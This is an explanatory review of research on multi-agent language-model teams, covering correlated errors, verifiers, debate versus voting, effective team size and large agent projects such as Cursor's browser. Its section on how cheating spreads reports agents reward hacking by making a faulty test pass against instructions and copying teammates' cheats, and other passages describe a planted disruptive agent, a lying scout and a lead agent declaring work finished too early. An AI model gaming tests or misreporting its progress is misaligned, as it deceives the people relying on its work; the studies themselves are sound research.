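Shared mistakes also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. If 15 models made independent mistakes and each was right 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

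Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models yes-or-no questions 25 times each. None of the five ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. When the models were asked to vary their output more, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. When several models got a mathematics question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The question sets had only 35 to 100 questions each, and the models were not the strongest available.

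Shared knowledge explains only part of this agreement. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed more often than chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa corrects for agreement that arises because both models favor the same letter, so these models were responding similarly to the particular string.

Agreement is more useful when wrong answers vary, which they can't do on a yes-or-no question. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest with numerical answers, the most common mistake accounted for only 20% to 63% of a model's wrong responses, compared with 65% to 87% on an easier set. That may be why a jury of models can do well in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of picking the best of 12 solutions that one model wrote for each problem. Agreement among different models did better than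 a single-model verifier on every benchmark, in one case by 9.6 percentage points.

Strong models from different companies may also miss different things when they act as verifiers. The researchers who read the wrong verdicts found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. The 60% found by Kim, Garg and colleagues is consistent with this because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The overlap between verifiers may not be low, however, since two verifiers that each erred independently on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

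The clearest evidence of a blind spot shared by author and verifier comes from questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers from six models without saying who had written them. A verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had written itself, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each author's mistakes were. This favours the redundancy reading, because the verifiers started with a fresh context and so were not defending an answer they remembered giving.

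Stacking up verifiers helps less if they all miss the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability *α* of passing a check. The share of wrong answers that survive *k* checks is then the average of *α*ᵏ. Suppose a single check misses 20% of errors. If every error has the same 20% chance of getting through, three checks let through 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose a tenth of the errors always get through and the rest have an 11% chance. One check still misses 20%, but three checks let through

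0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 10%,

and no number of further checks of the same kind will bring that below 10%.

A verifier that runs on the same model as the author can still be useful if it does something the author didn't. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives the examples of looking up a source, repeating a calculation, and concentrating on one disputed claim. Starting with a fresh context may also help. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) assumes that it does in its model of teams, but describes the assumption as plausible, not established. A direct test would give the same checking instructions to the author mid-task and to a fresh copy of the model.

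### Three forecasts that went wrong

Later agents in a team can add confidence without adding evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five kinds of team on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. All the teams ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same tools, with no web search.

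One question was whether the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, would beat a 7.5-point spread. Four teams answered 50%, in effect declining to forecast because they had no useful information. The fifth, a pipeline of a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster, answered 25%, and the Bills beat the spread. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that the forecaster could not decline once the earlier agents had written an analysis, even one with no real evidence.

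Another question was whether crude oil would hit $100 in April, which it did. The pipeline gave a probability of 85%, and two other teams gave 55% and 58%. A team whose agents criticised one another's forecasts gave 12%, and a team that had to reach consensus gave 15%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe this as peer critique eliminating a correct minority view, but they infer this from the gap between teams rather than from the debating agents' initial beliefs. A third question, about an actress who did go on to receive an Oscar nomination, provides better evidence of convergence. The consensus team's agents began with varied forecasts and settled on 35%, while the other four teams gave 83% to 87%.

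These are the three questions on which the teams disagreed most, so they exaggerate the usual effect. Over all 100 questions, the pipeline had the best average Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The pipeline scored 0.153, peer critique 0.170, consensus 0.181 and the betting market 0.152. None of the differences between teams was statistically significant in paired tests. Forecasting far from 50% gave the pipeline a score of 0.56 on the Bills question, where a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, but it doesn't seem to have hurt the pipeline overall.

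### Naming the culprit without fixing the problem

In the simulated kitchen built by Heo and colleagues, hidden instructions made one agent disruptive in one of three ways, and the difficulty came after the disruption was detected. The researchers recorded whether any single message named the disruptive agent, described the problem and told that agent what to do.

| Disruptive behaviour | Named the agent | Also described the problem | Also gave an instruction |
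|---|---|---|---|
| Promising one job and doing another | 90% | 61% | 12% |
| Taking over teammates' jobs | 88% | 54% | 20% |
| Leaving ingredients where they slowed later steps | 97% | 31% | 13% |

Teams named the third kind of agent most often but hardly recovered from it. In 64 of 90 runs, agents repeated the same request to it without adding new information. The symptom, such as a missing tomato slice, appeared several steps after the cause, so the agents knew whom to blame but not what had happened. Teams recovered most clearly from the agent that broke its promises, because they could compare what it said with the state of the kitchen and cover for it.

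The researchers had fixed the disruptive agent's behaviour, so no message could change it. The experiment therefore measures how well teams work around a bad member. A merely confused agent might have responded to correction.

The instruction to identify who was causing trouble raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 in teams with the third kind of disruptive agent. In healthy teams, it led agents to blame someone for ordinary delays and lowered output by three soups out of eight. Given these effects, the instruction would raise average output only if more than about 59% of teams had such a disruptive agent.

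Agents in a team also have to judge which teammates to believe. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted accurate reports. When the scout lied most, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic cautions that making an agent more sceptical may also lead it to dismiss a lone teammate who is right. But Mythos 5 also did best when the team needed to heed such a teammate, solving about 85% of Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks in groups of four, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. More capable models may therefore be able to discount false reports without dismissing lone teammates who are right.

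### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on it with 20,111 agents. About 16,000 of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the rest ran on five other commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

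When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, which labelled each piece accepted or rejected. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The first-round cheating therefore came from the wording of the instructions, which supports the design reading.

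Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. After a single accepted cheat appeared in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped later agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed the next agents how to pass, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats copied them.

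Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and delivering warnings before the system accepts anything. The experiments did not test another obvious remedy, deleting rejected cheats from the record.

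Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and was 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Vaid assigned only the planted cheat at random, so part of that gap may reflect when and where the agents were working. The spread also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents in networks that worked on a second problem cheated.

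Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed agents code from a model that had learned to cheat during training. After ten examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model refused, so the company that made a model is a poor predictor of how its agents will behave. Hu and colleagues also found that code review reduced the number of cheats a team delivered, though verifiers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

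### A norm, or a guess about what the task permits?

Vaid compares these results with research on social norms, in which people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval. But an agent might also copy a cheat because it infers something about the grader from the cheat's acceptance. Its instructions forbid cheating, but it can see from the record that cheating passes, so it may conclude that passing is what really counts.

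Much of the evidence fits this second account. The sentence about acceptance made agents cheat even when they had no teammates to imitate. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying of an accepted cheat from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, perhaps because passing the test no longer looked like success. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but, as in debates, the stated reason may not be the real one.

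Many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which permission can't explain. The simplest explanation is that the cheat showed them how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. Even showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

The purely social part seems smaller. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, but 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The agents also did not learn a lasting norm. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the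 time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had seen an empty record.

Vaid's experiments can't fully show whether agents cheat because they are following a norm or because they guess that cheating is permitted, since an accepted cheat shows both what teammates do and what the grader allows. A further experiment could show agents an accepted cheat from another project, with a different grader and a method that wouldn't work on their own problem. If the agents still started cheating, that would suggest they were following the example of others, because they would have little reason to think their own grader permits it.

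## Measuring how much each added agent contributes

Agents that copy one another, or that make the same mistakes without communicating, add less to a team than their number suggests. Similarly, pollsters learn less from ten people in one household than from ten people in different households, because members of a household tend to think alike. The statistician Leslie Kish published a correction for this in 1965. It can also be used to calculate a team's effective size, which is the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the correlated ones.

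### Counting correlated votes

Suppose each of *N* agents answers correctly with probability *p*, and score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One agent's score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If the correlation between any two agents' scores is *r*, the team's average score has variance

(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

For *M* independent agents, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective team size:

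*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.8, ten agents count as 1.22 independent agents and thirty count as 1.24. With *r* = 0.1, ten count as 5.3 and thirty as 7.7. However many agents join, the effective size stays below 1/*r*, which is 1.25 when *r* = 0.8 and 10 when *r* = 0.1.

The difference matters for voting. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a standard approximation puts a majority vote of 7.7 effective agents at about 89% correct. For 1.24 effective agents it gives 69%, so the other 29 agents have added nothing. (The approximation is rough for so few voters, which is why the figure falls slightly below 70%.)

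This correlation can arise without the agents communicating, since copies of a model can share a misconception. Part of it also comes from some questions being hard for every agent.

### A law for teams of debaters

The formula applies to a team of one given size. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, published in June 2026, Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna ask how the correlation changes as a team grows. They assume that *r* = *c*/*N*ᵝ, which makes the effective size

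*N* / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)/*N*ᵝ).

The parameter *c* sets how strongly agents are correlated, and *β* sets how fast that correlation fades as the team grows. If *β* is 0, the correlation doesn't fade, and the effective size can't exceed 1/*c*. If *β* is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With *β* = 0.25, for example, doubling a large team increases its effective size by only about 19%. If *β* is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

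The main experiments used teams of up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The questions came from MMLU-Hard (difficult four-option questions), GPQA and GSM-Hard (mathematics problems with numerical answers). Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice, and the conditions differed in what it read before each revision. In debates, it read the answers of all the other agents. In self-correction, it read only its own previous answer, presented as if a peer had written it. In a placebo condition, it read other agents' answers to unrelated questions.

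Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly measured a team's effective size by the variety of its final answers. They calculated 2ᴴ, where *H* is the entropy of the answers in bits. This equals 1 if all agents agree and 4 if they split evenly among four answers. The table gives the results for thirty agents.

| What agents read before revising | MMLU-Hard | GPQA | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective team size** | | | |
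| Peers' answers (debate) | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.79 |
| Own answer (self-correction) | 1.21 | 1.29 | 6.10 |
| Irrelevant text (placebo) | 1.37 | 1.76 | 6.44 |
| **Questions on which all thirty gave the same wrong answer** | | | |
| Peers' answers | 30% | 48% | 26% |
| Own answer | 24% | 35% | 3% |
| Irrelevant text | 14% | 11% | 2% |

Thirty debaters therefore produced hardly more variety on MMLU-Hard than a single agent would. The measure cannot exceed 4 on a four-option question, which allows at most four different answers, so 1.12 should not be compared with 30. Thirty fully independent agents would score only about 2.6 if each chose the right answer 70% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. The measure also treats agreement on a right answer the same as agreement on a wrong one, so a team that was always right would score 1. The rows on unanimous errors are better evidence of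 a problem, because no voting rule can recover an answer that nobody gave.

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula to 44 combinations of model, task and condition, and it explained at least 97% of the variation in each. A close fit is easy to get, since any quantity with a fixed maximum falls along nearly the same curve once it is divided by *N*. Predicting the effective size of larger teams is a harder test. When fitted only to teams of two, three and five, the formula did this with an average error of 5.5% for Qwen, 5.8% for Ministral-8B and 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. A simpler version with *β* fixed at 0 did almost as well, with errors of 6.6% to 14.1%. *β* matters mainly for mathematics problems without debate, where the number of possible answers is unlimited.

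### How communication raises correlation

Bertalanič and Fortuna also model what happens during a debate. Suppose that whenever an agent with a minority answer reads a peer with the team's most common answer, it switches to that answer with probability *a*. If it reads *k* peers in each of *t* rounds, and the correlation starts at *r*₀, the correlation afterwards is roughly

1 − (1 − *r*₀)(1 − *a*)ᵏᵗ.

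With *r*₀ = 0.5 and *a* = 0.05, reading four peers in each of three rounds raises the correlation to 0.73. The effective size of a thirty-agent team then falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

The formula depends only on the product *kt*, so reading two peers for six rounds should have the same effect as reading four peers for three. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, both arrangements gave agreement scores between 0.66 and 0.69. Developers who limit which agents can read each other may therefore gain little if they also add rounds. The match was looser for debates with a single round. The derivation assumes that agents holding the most common answer never abandon it, but on GSM-Hard only 54% to 63% of them still held it after two rounds.

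On GSM-Hard, communication clearly made agents more alike. Agreement was about 0.51 before any revision, rose to 0.78 after debate, and fell to 0.42 after self-correction. On MMLU-Hard, agreement was already about 0.97 before the agents exchanged a message, so debate can't have caused the redundancy there, which supports the redundancy reading for the multiple-choice questions. On the mathematics problems, debate added correlation that near-identical copies would not have had on their own.

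### The placebo

On GSM-Hard, irrelevant text preserved about as much variety as self-correction did, with effective sizes of 6.44 and 6.10. The two also matched for a version of Qwen with about four times as many parameters. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gains usually credited to debate among copies of one model come from the chance to reconsider.

A single agent's first answer was correct on 10.0% of GSM-Hard math problems. Thirty agents that voted after self-correction reached 28.2%, and thirty that voted after debate reached 26.4%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. On the other two problem sets, the accuracy of debate and self-correction differed by less than a percentage point. Part of the large gain on GSM-Hard may come from the prompt, which told agents to write their answer before their reasoning, so they couldn't use any written reasoning until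 their first revision.

On GSM-Hard, peer content removed more than two-thirds of the variety in answers that self-correction preserved, but accuracy hardly changed because much of that variety was different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether agents were right or wrong together, instead of whether their answers matched, every condition had a hard ceiling, including self-correction on GSM-Hard at about 1.4.

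### Mixing models

Splitting teams equally among Qwen, Llama and Ministral raised the fitted ceiling from 1.18 to 1.86 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.24 to 1.80 on GPQA and from 1.74 to 2.85 on GSM-Hard. It didn't remove the ceiling, because *β* stayed at 0, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe mixing models as the only change they tested that escapes it. The measured gains were also smaller than the fitted ones. Thirty mixed agents had an effective size of 1.34 on MMLU-Hard and 2.25 on GSM-Hard. In mathematics, agents that all used the same model and didn't debate kept far more variety than these mixed teams.

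A more varied team can also be less accurate. The mixed team was right on 32.0% of GSM-Hard problems, compared with 26.4% for the all-Qwen team, but on only 44.5% of MMLU-Hard questions, compared with 57.9%. The comparison is rough because the mixed teams answered only a subset of the questions. Adding a weaker model makes the team's errors less alike partly because the weaker model makes more errors. As with the verifiers that shared an author's blind spots, a different model is useful only if it is right where the others are wrong.

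### Lost output without a lazy agent

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared agents with people by fitting a single fixed correlation to each of three studies of human groups. The human values ranged from 0.02 to 0.35, with 0.12 for Ringelmann's rope-pullers and 0.35 for the shouting students. The values for debating models were higher, at 0.56 on GSM-Hard and 0.85 on MMLU-Hard. Eight debaters with a correlation of 0.85 count as 1.15, while eight rope-pullers with a correlation of 0.12 count as 4.3, which fits Ringelmann's result that eight men pulled about half as hard as the sum of their solo efforts.

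Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the likeness is only structural. The human studies measured output such as force, while the agent experiments measured variety. Nobody recorded whether one man's pull rose and fell with another's, so 0.12 is only the value that makes the curve fit. It would be fairer to give people the same multiple-choice questions as the agents and count their answers in the same way.

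A second man who pulls a rope exactly as the first does still adds force, but a second agent that reaches the same answer by the same reasoning adds almost no new information, however careful its work. A team of agents can therefore lose productivity even when every member works hard. Debating agents processed far more text than self-correcting ones. With thirty agents on MMLU-Hard, debate used about 91,000 prompt tokens per effective agent, and self-correction used about 7,500.

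Most of these results come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and every agent had the same job and no tools. The more capable models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested were even more redundant. Thirty copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an effective size of 1.04 on GSM-Hard, though better models also agree more often just because they are right more often.

Nearly all the questions had a single correct answer. In a pilot on 30 programming problems, ten debating agents had an effective size of 1.9 when measured by the code they wrote, but only 1.1 when measured by which tests the code passed. Their programs looked different but mostly passed and failed the same tests.

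### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) study accuracy directly, using a theorem about how agents' beliefs change during a debate. In their model, each agent keeps a count of support for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, and it gives each answer with probability equal to its belief in it. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

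Suppose that five identical agents each begin with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, a 60% belief in the right answer. On average, three of the five will give the right answer. Each agent's expected belief after reading them is

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%.

All five agents might answer correctly, which raises the belief to 80%, or all five might answer wrongly, which lowers it to 30%. The possible changes average out to zero, so the expected belief stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Debate can still make the agents more certain, but on average it doesn't make any of them more likely to be right.

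The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when all agents start with the same beliefs and everyone reads everyone, but it can fail when three agents are arranged in a line and each reads only its neighbours. Most importantly, the model counts answers as votes and ignores the arguments for them. In the model, a sound argument for the right answer persuades no better than a poor argument for a wrong one, so the result follows largely from leaving persuasion out. The theorem is most useful as a baseline. If debate improves accuracy, right answers must spread more easily than wrong ones, as they did in some of the experiments on switching.

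Voting on the agents' first answers is a strong alternative to debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% across seven question sets, while five agents averaged 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 76.9% when they voted. Voting's lead came entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics, and debate averaged 1.3 points higher on the other five sets. Scoring can also reverse the result. On GSM8K, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0% with an older way of extracting answers, but voting won by 94.0% to 88.7% once every agent wrote its answer in a fixed format.

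Choi and colleagues report that agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat across rounds, as expected of a martingale. This was true of most sets, but Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, the average stayed near 50%, though Qwen agents working alone got 81.4% of the same problems right. The average therefore seems to have leveled off only after a large initial drop.

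Letting agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority raised the two-round average to 76.3%, still just short of voting without debate.

Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group of independent voters will almost always choose the right answer, provided it is the single answer each voter is most likely to give. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose it. Thirty agents can therefore make a vote more predictable while contributing little more than one agent would.

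### When group size changes the outcome

Adding agents can change what a group decides even when no answer is more correct than another. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words, and both gained points if the words matched. Agents remembered only their recent turns, and the rules did not reward agreement across the whole group. To study very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated the game from those probabilities.

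Groups nearly always settled on one word, but often not the one individual agents initially preferred. In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some initial preferences, reversed others and created preferences where single agents had none. The four models began with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

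In small groups, a word that got ahead by chance soon filled most agents' memories and often won. In larger groups, chance averaged out, leaving only the model's own tendency to favour one word when responding to a mixed history. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the same word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and 100% at the largest. Depending on the model and the words, the outcome became fixed with as few as two agents or remained open with about 10,000.

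Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, because testing one agent would not reveal the group's bias. The bias needs interaction, so redundancy alone can't explain it. Copies of one model tend to respond to past turns in the same way, but this tendency has no effect until there are past turns to respond to. Pressure from a majority has little to do with the bias, since agents met in pairs and earned points for matching.

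### Which tasks gain from a team

Effective team size is a useful measure when every agent answers the same question. It is much less useful for a team that divides up its work, where one agent may read a company's accounts while another reads the news. The results below, from Kim and colleagues, show how much this difference matters. They give the change in score relative to a single agent for four kinds of team.

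| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all six tasks was −0.3%. Results differed between finance and Minecraft crafting because of how well the work could be divided. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. Complexity doesn't explain the difference, because the two tasks had almost the same score on the researchers' complexity scale. The small losses on software bugs are weak evidence, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of them.

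In the experiments where independent teams had large losses on some tasks, a program joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so these losses don't conflict with the strong results for voting.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict a team's performance. It explained 37.3% of the variation in held-out data. A simpler version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so detailed measures of messages, overlap and overhead added very little. The full version was more useful for choosing among the five set-ups. It picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a rule based on ability alone. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, which had 180 combinations, Kim and colleagues describe this result as 87% of unseen tasks. The later paper held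 out combinations of model and team, not whole tasks, so a developer with a new kind of task would still need to try it with both a single agent and a team.

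## Reports from large working teams

In most of the experiments described so far, small teams worked on short tasks. In 2026, companies began to report on projects in which hundreds or thousands of agents worked together for days. Early attempts often failed because agents got in each other's way or lost track of the project. Later attempts did better, usually after developers divided the work more carefully and gave the agents a reliable way to check it.

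### Twenty agents waiting for one file

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had agents build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a first design in which all agents had equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Before writing to the file, it had to take a lock, which made the others wait until it had finished.

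Cursor's agents held the file's lock for too long, forgot to release it, or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that an agent's update would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for hard problems or for the browser as a whole.

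Cursor's next design had separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers completed the tasks without talking to each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems, but Lin's longer account from February, *Towards self-driving codebases*, shows that Cursor needed several more attempts. The slowest worker held up each cycle, so Cursor gave planning and supervision to a single lead agent. That agent slept at random, would not create more than a few tasks, did work itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin thinks these problems arose because the agent had too many jobs.

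In the final design, a main planner hands parts of the project to subplanners. Each worker edits its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. Cursor dropped the judge. It also dropped an agent that approved every change, because hundreds of workers had to wait for its approval. Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, and that most of their changes did not conflict (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

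### Why did the agents avoid hard tasks?

The small, safe changes look like diffusion of responsibility. Giving each part of the project an owner seems to have helped, as appointing a safety lead did in the hospital experiments. But a flat team also gives agents a practical reason to keep changes small. A large change takes longer, so a teammate is more likely to edit the same code in the meantime. Suppose conflicting edits arrive at random, once an hour on average. A five-minute change then has a 92% chance of avoiding a conflict (e^(−1/12)), and a three-hour change has a 5% chance (e^(−3)). Lin describes the agents as avoiding conflict, which fits both explanations.

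The models were also cautious when they had clear ownership of the work. They tended to produce only a few tasks when told to "generate many tasks", but were much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100. Some of the caution may therefore come from how models interpret vague instructions, whether or not they have teammates.

Cursor did not run a controlled comparison. It changed its prompts and instructions along with the team's structure, so the improvement can't be credited to the hierarchy alone. Lin considers the prompts more important than either the model or the software that coordinates the agents.

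### Did the browser work?

Cursor's January post showed the browser in a video and linked to more than a million lines of code, but gave no instructions for running it. Two days later, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that they had checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor soon added instructions. Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he followed them and got a working browser that displayed pages mostly correctly, with some obvious glitches.

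Both reports can be right, because Cursor had deliberately let agents save code with errors in it. When Cursor required every change to be perfect, a single typing error could halt the whole project as many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's work. Lin says that errors stayed at a low, steady rate once Cursor relaxed the rule. A project run this way may rarely have an error-free version until someone sets out to make one. The January post did not mention this policy, so its readers had no reason to expect broken code.

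Opinions of the browser's quality were mixed. Cursor's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, was impressed that the browser worked at all but called it bloated and "definitely not a good browser engine". The agents also did not build the browser entirely from scratch. They used an outside library for some page layouts, and one agent added an existing JavaScript engine because the agents building a new one had not finished.

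The critic embedding-shapes then used a single agent to build a basic browser in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. Willison (2026) tried it and reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his site well apart from a missing image. The comparison suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of what a team has achieved, but it isn't a proper single-agent baseline, because a skilled person directed the agent and Cursor was attempting a much larger browser.

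### Agent teams as networks of computers

Engineers who build distributed systems, which are networks of computers, have long dealt with problems like Cursor's. Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that agent teams resemble these systems in four ways: each member has only its own information, members work at the same time, they coordinate by sending messages, and any of them can fail.

In a test of the comparison, teams of up to five agents worked on three kinds of programming job: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a drawing. Each job had twenty parts, each with its own tests. In the most parallel version, eighteen parts were independent of each other, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. The teams ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

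The teams that chose their own tasks were slower, failed more tests, exchanged more messages and had more idle rounds, in which agents communicated but completed nothing. Their token use rose with team size, but their speed did not. Even with tasks assigned in advance, teams gained little on the most serial jobs, where they used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and worked only 1.13 times as fast. Teams with assigned tasks also waited longer for their slowest member. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds for self-organising teams, in which a fast agent can take over work that a slow one hasn't started.

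These experiments reproduce some of Cursor's problems but not others:

| Problem at Cursor | Closest result in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Agents waited for the lock | Idle rounds, some of them caused by agents blocking each other |
| Agents edited the same code | Simultaneous edits and overwritten files |
| The slowest worker delayed the cycle | Longer waits in teams with assigned tasks |
| Agents avoided hard tasks | Not measured |
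| The lead agent stopped delegating or declared success too early | Not measured |

The theory has most trouble explaining why agents avoid hard tasks. A computer in a network normally runs whatever job it receives, whereas an agent can choose an easier one. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the theory often assumes well-defined failures such as crashes, while an agent can also fail by misunderstanding something. The theory could still help if agents avoid large tasks because of conflicts. In that case, agents should take on more large tasks when nobody else can edit the same code.

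### Sixteen agents without a manager

A flat team can work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no manager and chose their own tasks. Cursor's agents had all needed the same lock, but each lock in Carlini's team covered only one task, so an agent that found a task taken could pick another.

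The team wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, was generally impressed with it. However, new features often broke old ones, and the compiler had to call GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux.

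Carlini's agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, which sounds much like how Cursor's flat team behaved. This habit probably did less harm for Carlini's agents because the compiler's test suites contained hundreds of separate tests. Agents could work on different failures, and a difficult one stayed on the list until an agent fixed it.

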